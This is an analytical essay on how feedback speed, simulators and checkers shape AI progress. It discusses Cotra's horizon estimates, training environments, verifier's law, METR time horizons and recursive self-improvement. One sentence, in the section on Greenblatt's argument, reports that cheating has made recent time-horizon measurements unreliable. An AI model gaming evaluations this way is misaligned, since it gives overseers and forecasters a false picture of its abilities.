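$F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of samples that a model of that size needs. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell which of two slightly different models is better. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every word, so its horizon can be about a second. If a model's work is scored only at the end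 of the day, the horizon may be a whole day.

Compute in the formula is proportional to $H$, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much compute. Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. With $K$ = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion samples, or roughly 2×10²⁵ operations. At her price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that costs about $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 100 billion in place of the parameter count, but 3 billion gives her answer.) A horizon of ten hours would raise the cost to $2 billion, and one of six minutes would lower it to $20 million.

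For a transformative model, she considered three ranges.

| Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3×10³⁴ |
| 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

She took the long range seriously because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably shaped that ability over generations that each lasted months or years, so it might take a similar amount of experience to tell whether one model learns better than another. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

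### Objections to a single horizon

Most tasks combine skills with different delays. A StarCraft player needs reflexes all the time, tactics several times a game, and one strategy for the whole game. In Cotra's simple method of averaging the delays, a share $q$ of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. With $q$ = 0.8 the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with $q$ = 0.2 it is 4.4 years. The compute estimates for these two values differ by a factor of about 150,000, and nobody knows the right value of $q$.

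Long delays in feedback may also matter less than they seem to. Suppose a simulated creature has to learn to walk, and then gets its reward only if it goes left for 10,000 steps. Walking is complicated, but the creature gets quick feedback on it. It has to wait much longer to find out whether it chose the right direction, but that choice is simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra thinks OpenAI's Dota 2 agent may have been an example of this. It trained with a horizon of about two minutes, far shorter than a game, and its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Human ratings can also shorten the horizon if people can recognise early which actions will lead to good results later.

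The formula also assumes that computation is the main constraint. It has no term for clock time or for running the environment, which Cotra expected to take much less computation than running the model. She knew that time would be a problem, and thought the long-horizon case would work only if the model ran thousands of times a second and human interaction provided only a tiny part of its data. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of experience takes about nine hours. That speed is possible in a simulated world but not in a drug trial. A year-long game and a year-long trial have the same $H$, but buying more chips can shorten only the game.

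Compute also may not grow in exact proportion to the horizon, since Hilton and colleagues found that their digit-naming task needed a fixed amount of compute in addition to the part that grew with the horizon.

Events since 2020 favour the shorter horizons, at least for small tasks. Cotra noted that no model had yet been shown to learn something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. GPT-6 Astra has now learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many actions as people take. Language models like it start with text prediction, which has a very short horizon, and probably never train on episodes that last a subjective year. Their success at small games is only weak evidence about learning a profession over months. Even a good estimate of the horizon wouldn't have been enough to get the date right, because Cotra also underestimated the yearly growth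 in effective compute, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more chips, according to a later check reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

### Whether suitable environments could run out

Cotra's formula assumes that somebody can supply a task that teaches the desired abilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this in 2020. Many environments may lead a network towards general intelligence by small improvements, or few may do so and most may teach it only narrow skills. Ngo took the second possibility seriously because researchers had repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence and then found that it didn't. Programs mastered chess, Go and StarCraft, for example, without learning to do anything else.

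Nobody designed our ancestors' surroundings to make them intelligent, which makes human evolution look like a counterexample. Ngo replied that anyone able to raise it must come from an environment that produced intelligence, however rare such environments are. Our ancestors also had dexterous hands and long childhoods and lived in large groups, and a simulator might need several of these features. Even free use of tools would be hard to simulate, since the best video games don't come close to it.

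One reply was that researchers already had plenty of unsolved tasks. Lack of a simulator had never held back work on Go, and more Atari games wouldn't have helped an agent solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ngo responded that a field can have many unsolved tasks and still lack the ones that would lead to general intelligence. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times more compute. He conceded that his argument was much weaker for 2020 than for later decades.

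The reply holds up well for games, where better learning methods produced large gains under unchanged rules. For language models, Ngo's concern looks more relevant now than it did then, because people at AI laboratories call good environments a key bottleneck. But they mostly want a larger supply of realistic tasks, whereas Ngo was asking which environments produce general ability. Predicting text turned out to be surprisingly good for that purpose. Ngo agreed that GPT-3, the large language model released that year, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

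### Ease of checking

A simpler rule comes from Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can confirm the answer quickly. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He lists five properties that help:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
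2. Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

He predicts that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but it takes years to find out whether it is healthy.

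Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is a weak test because, by his own account, almost every popular benchmark has the first four properties, which leaves few without them for comparison. The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only "solvable" problems, and a defender can always say that an unsolved problem had no solution.

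Wei's rule accounts for how easily a result can be checked, but not for what each attempt requires or how likely it is to succeed. A camera can confirm in a moment that a robot has inserted a memory card, but each try still takes several seconds and requires a person nearby. *Montezuma's Revenge* is easy to score but hard to learn by random exploration. The rule becomes more useful for forecasting if it also requires that attempts take little time and supervision, and that the system succeed occasionally at the start.

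### Whether better environments would speed up the trend

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting a jump in progress when companies start buying good environments, even if environments limit progress. He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress, but thought the existing trend already included them. AI has improved steadily because of many separate advances, each of which seemed like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Progress would slow if these advances stopped, so one more of them maintains the trend rather than accelerating it.

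Greenblatt considers several ways he could be wrong. Companies might be wasting much of their compute on botched training runs, but he estimates that even if fixing this had the same effect as quadrupling their compute, it would bring only about half a year of progress. AI systems might begin to build their own environments, but he expects them to help people with this first, so the effect should grow gradually. He guesses that a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time before it could do most of the work alone, and he put that about three years away. He doesn't rule out a real break in the trend, and counts perhaps two in the past 20 years.

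So far his prediction looks right for software. METR put the doubling time of its time horizons at about four months in 2025, and coverage of its chart in 2026 gave the same figure, although laboratories had spent heavily on environments in the meantime. However, cheating has made the newest measurements unreliable, and nobody can observe how fast time horizons would have grown without that spending.

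His argument is also about the overall pace of progress, so environments could still have a large effect on which skills improve. A company that buys thousands of accounting tasks may get a model that is much better at accounting, even if the general trend doesn't change.

### Irpan's list after eight years

Irpan's five properties from early 2018 make a good test, because most of the important cases came later. The table rates seven of those cases. The ratings are judgements, and other people might rate a few cases differently.

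| Case | Plentiful experience | Simplified problem | Self-play | Clean reward | Quick rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 team (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Beat the world champions |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Ranked first |
| ANYmal (2021) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Climbed stairs |
| Cooling of buildings (2022) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Used 9–13% less energy |
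| Inserting a memory card (2024) | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Succeeded 100 times in 100 |
| Coding models (2026) | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Passed 80% of SWE-bench Pro |
| Sepsis treatment (2018) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Benefit unproven |

Irpan said that none of the properties was necessary, and the cases in the table support this. They give less support to his other claim, that having more of the properties is better. Coding models and the memory-card robot have the fewest, yet both succeeded. The sepsis policy has slightly more, and nobody knows whether it works. Plentiful experience wasn't enough to win NetHack.

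The two exceptions began with a policy that was already partly competent. The coding models had learned from text and the robot from human demonstrations, so early attempts sometimes succeeded. BCOOLER, the cooling agent, had an existing controller to fall back on. A competent starting point therefore belongs on the list. Irpan did mention this elsewhere in the essay, when he suggested that reinforcement learning might become only the fine-tuning step after some other kind of training, which is how developers now train language models. He also suggested that harder, more varied environments could make learning easier, as they later did for OpenAI's robot hand. But he named about ten futures he found plausible and didn't say which he thought most likely, so some were bound to look right in hindsight.

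One of Irpan's guesses about simulation turned out to be too optimistic. Google had trained a network to predict the energy efficiency of its data centres, and he thought such a network was the kind of simulator an agent needed. BCOOLER's trials showed that accurate predictions of energy use aren't enough for control.

Failed projects rarely get a paper, so the table can't give the success rate of projects that have a given property.

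### Time horizons across domains

Forecasters would ideally have a measured rate of progress for each kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) comes closest to providing this. It estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and some data on Tesla's driving software.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
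| Using a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The levels are out of date, but the differences in growth rate are still informative. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

Driving fits the idea that slow, expensive feedback holds progress back, but computer use fits it less well. Websites and spreadsheets are also easy to copy and reset, yet the tasks AI could do there were far shorter. Epoch AI notes that on one such benchmark, people succeed about 73% of the time and typically take under two minutes, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Many of the failures came from clumsy clicking. A good simulator may be better evidence of how fast AI will improve at a skill than of how well AI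 performs it today.

METR warns that all these estimates are noisy. Many benchmarks lacked human times, so the researchers estimated how long the tasks take. Benchmark tasks also nearly always take little effort to run and score, which makes performance on them easy to improve with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore includes almost no domains with poor feedback. For example, it covers written science questions but no laboratory work.

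Results from 2026 also show a gap between software and robots in how well they handle new tasks. Software agents can do a reasonable job on thousands of tasks they have never seen, and robots mostly cannot. Success rates alone make robots look better because the tasks were so different. A fleet of 16 robots averaged 95% on eight tasks they had practised, while the best models completed only about 20% of a set of freelance computer projects, each different from the others.

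Besides simulation, training data and investment may help explain why AI has progressed faster in coding than in most other occupations. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that programmers leave their work itself on the internet, whereas most other occupations leave only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company from business books is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. AI companies have also invested more in coding, partly because it helps their own research.

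AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without human games, so recorded data isn't always necessary. Systems that became superhuman from records alone are harder to find. Driving has attracted enormous investment, so a lack of money doesn't explain much of its slow progress. But investment is also partly a result of good feedback, because companies put money where they can see improvement. Simulation probably accounts for a large share of the gap in progress between fields, though these comparisons aren't enough to estimate how large.

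### Feedback in AI research

If AI could speed up AI research, all the other forecasts would change. Some of this research gives very quick feedback. In one public contest, programmers try to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. According to a forum post quoted in Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*, the time on eight GPUs fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. At 3 minutes a run, one machine can test 480 ideas a day.

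Quick feedback has not yet made the contest easy for AI. The Decoder describes a METR study of 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain in speed took human contributors roughly 16 hours and cost about $2,500, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay for about a 4% improvement by people. AI agents had made only small contributions by then. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent in this position to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit.

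Other questions take months to answer. Researchers can't be sure that a change helps a large model until they train one. In the meantime they use small runs as crude simulators of large ones, and as with other simulators, the results may not carry over. Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a long run from the first, but only after using 50,000 GPU-hours. Faster coding does little to speed up this kind of work. If a project takes one week of programming and four weeks of training, an agent that programs eight times as fast shortens it from 5 weeks to about 4.1.

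Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put such limits into a model. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much training compute. Let $\dot A$ be the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capabilities of AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ changes when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating, without any growth in staff or compute, if

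$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is the new feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. Long training runs can reduce the 0.8% speedup in discovery, because a better AI may propose more experiments but doesn't get the results any sooner unless it also has more compute.

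Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

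The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and most of the other evidence comes from the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and that each person produces eight times as much code. OpenAI's own chart shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), who reproduced the chart, guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

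These self-reported figures show that researchers use AI a great deal, but not how much faster it makes their research. METR (2026) explains that estimating the speedup would require measuring the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and fixing it by hand.

Even very fast AI research might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Reed argues that AI shut inside a data centre can't become good at most real work. It couldn't tell whether it was improving, because its only measure would be its own tests. According to Reed, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that an automatic grader accepts. The AI also couldn't simulate a market, since customers' preferences aren't recorded anywhere until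 they act on them.

Reed's claim is too strong for physical tasks, since robots have already learned to walk and drones to race in simulators, with little or no real practice. It is more convincing for business, politics and war, where the outcome depends on how other people respond and a real attempt may be the only accurate test.

### A table for forecasters

The table rates six domains on the four properties that have mattered most. These are rough judgements too.

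| Domain | Cost per attempt | Delay | Fidelity | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Cents | Minutes | Exact | Exact for formal proofs, weaker for written arguments |
| Software | About $0.10 to $7.50 | Minutes to hours | Nearly exact | Tests, many of them flawed |
| AI research | Under 1 GPU-hour to over 100,000 | Minutes to months | Small runs predict large ones imperfectly | Exact for speed, poor for usefulness |
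| Driving | Tiny in simulation, high on the road | Seconds, but serious failures are rare | Good for cars, poor for people | Clear for collisions, weaker for good manners |
| Robot manipulation | Low in simulation, staff and robot time in reality | Seconds to minutes | Poor for contact and soft objects | Cameras or human labels |
| Laboratory and clinical research | Materials and staff, or a patient's treatment | A day to several years | Few accurate simulators | Clear outcomes, but noisy |

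The weakest entry in a row usually matters more than the average. Running many attempts doesn't help much if the checker rewards the wrong thing, and neither does a perfect checker that takes a year to return a result.

A forecaster may want to estimate how much longer the household tasks that robots can finish half the time will be in three years. METR's comparison has no figures for this, so the forecaster has to use a trend from another field. Driving gives a reasonable lower estimate because it also takes place in the physical world. At 0.6 doublings a year, tasks would become 3.5 times as long. Software gives a reasonable upper estimate. Its doubling time since 2019 is 196 days (METR, 2026), which would make tasks about 48 times as long in three years. Robot manipulation probably belongs between the two, because robots fail often enough to learn from their mistakes quickly, but their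 simulators are much less accurate than a copy of a software project.

The geometric mean of that range is about 13. If robots can now do unfamiliar five-minute tasks half the time, in three years they would do tasks of about an hour at the same success rate, with a range from 17 minutes to four hours. A 70% probability for this range seems reasonable. Larger fleets and better pretrained models could push the result above this range, and the work of resetting scenes and labelling attempts could keep it below.

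The table would overstate the importance of feedback if robots passed the four-hour mark while simulators of contact stayed as poor as they are now and fleets stayed small. In that case, pretraining would probably have replaced most of the practice. Growth of less than 3.5 times despite accurate new simulators would also count against the table and suggest that the hardware or the learning methods were the real obstacle. The strongest evidence against it would come from medicine, if AI systems began to choose treatments that succeed in trials as reliably as their programs now pass tests, without many more experiments to learn from. Slow feedback would then matter much less than the table implies.
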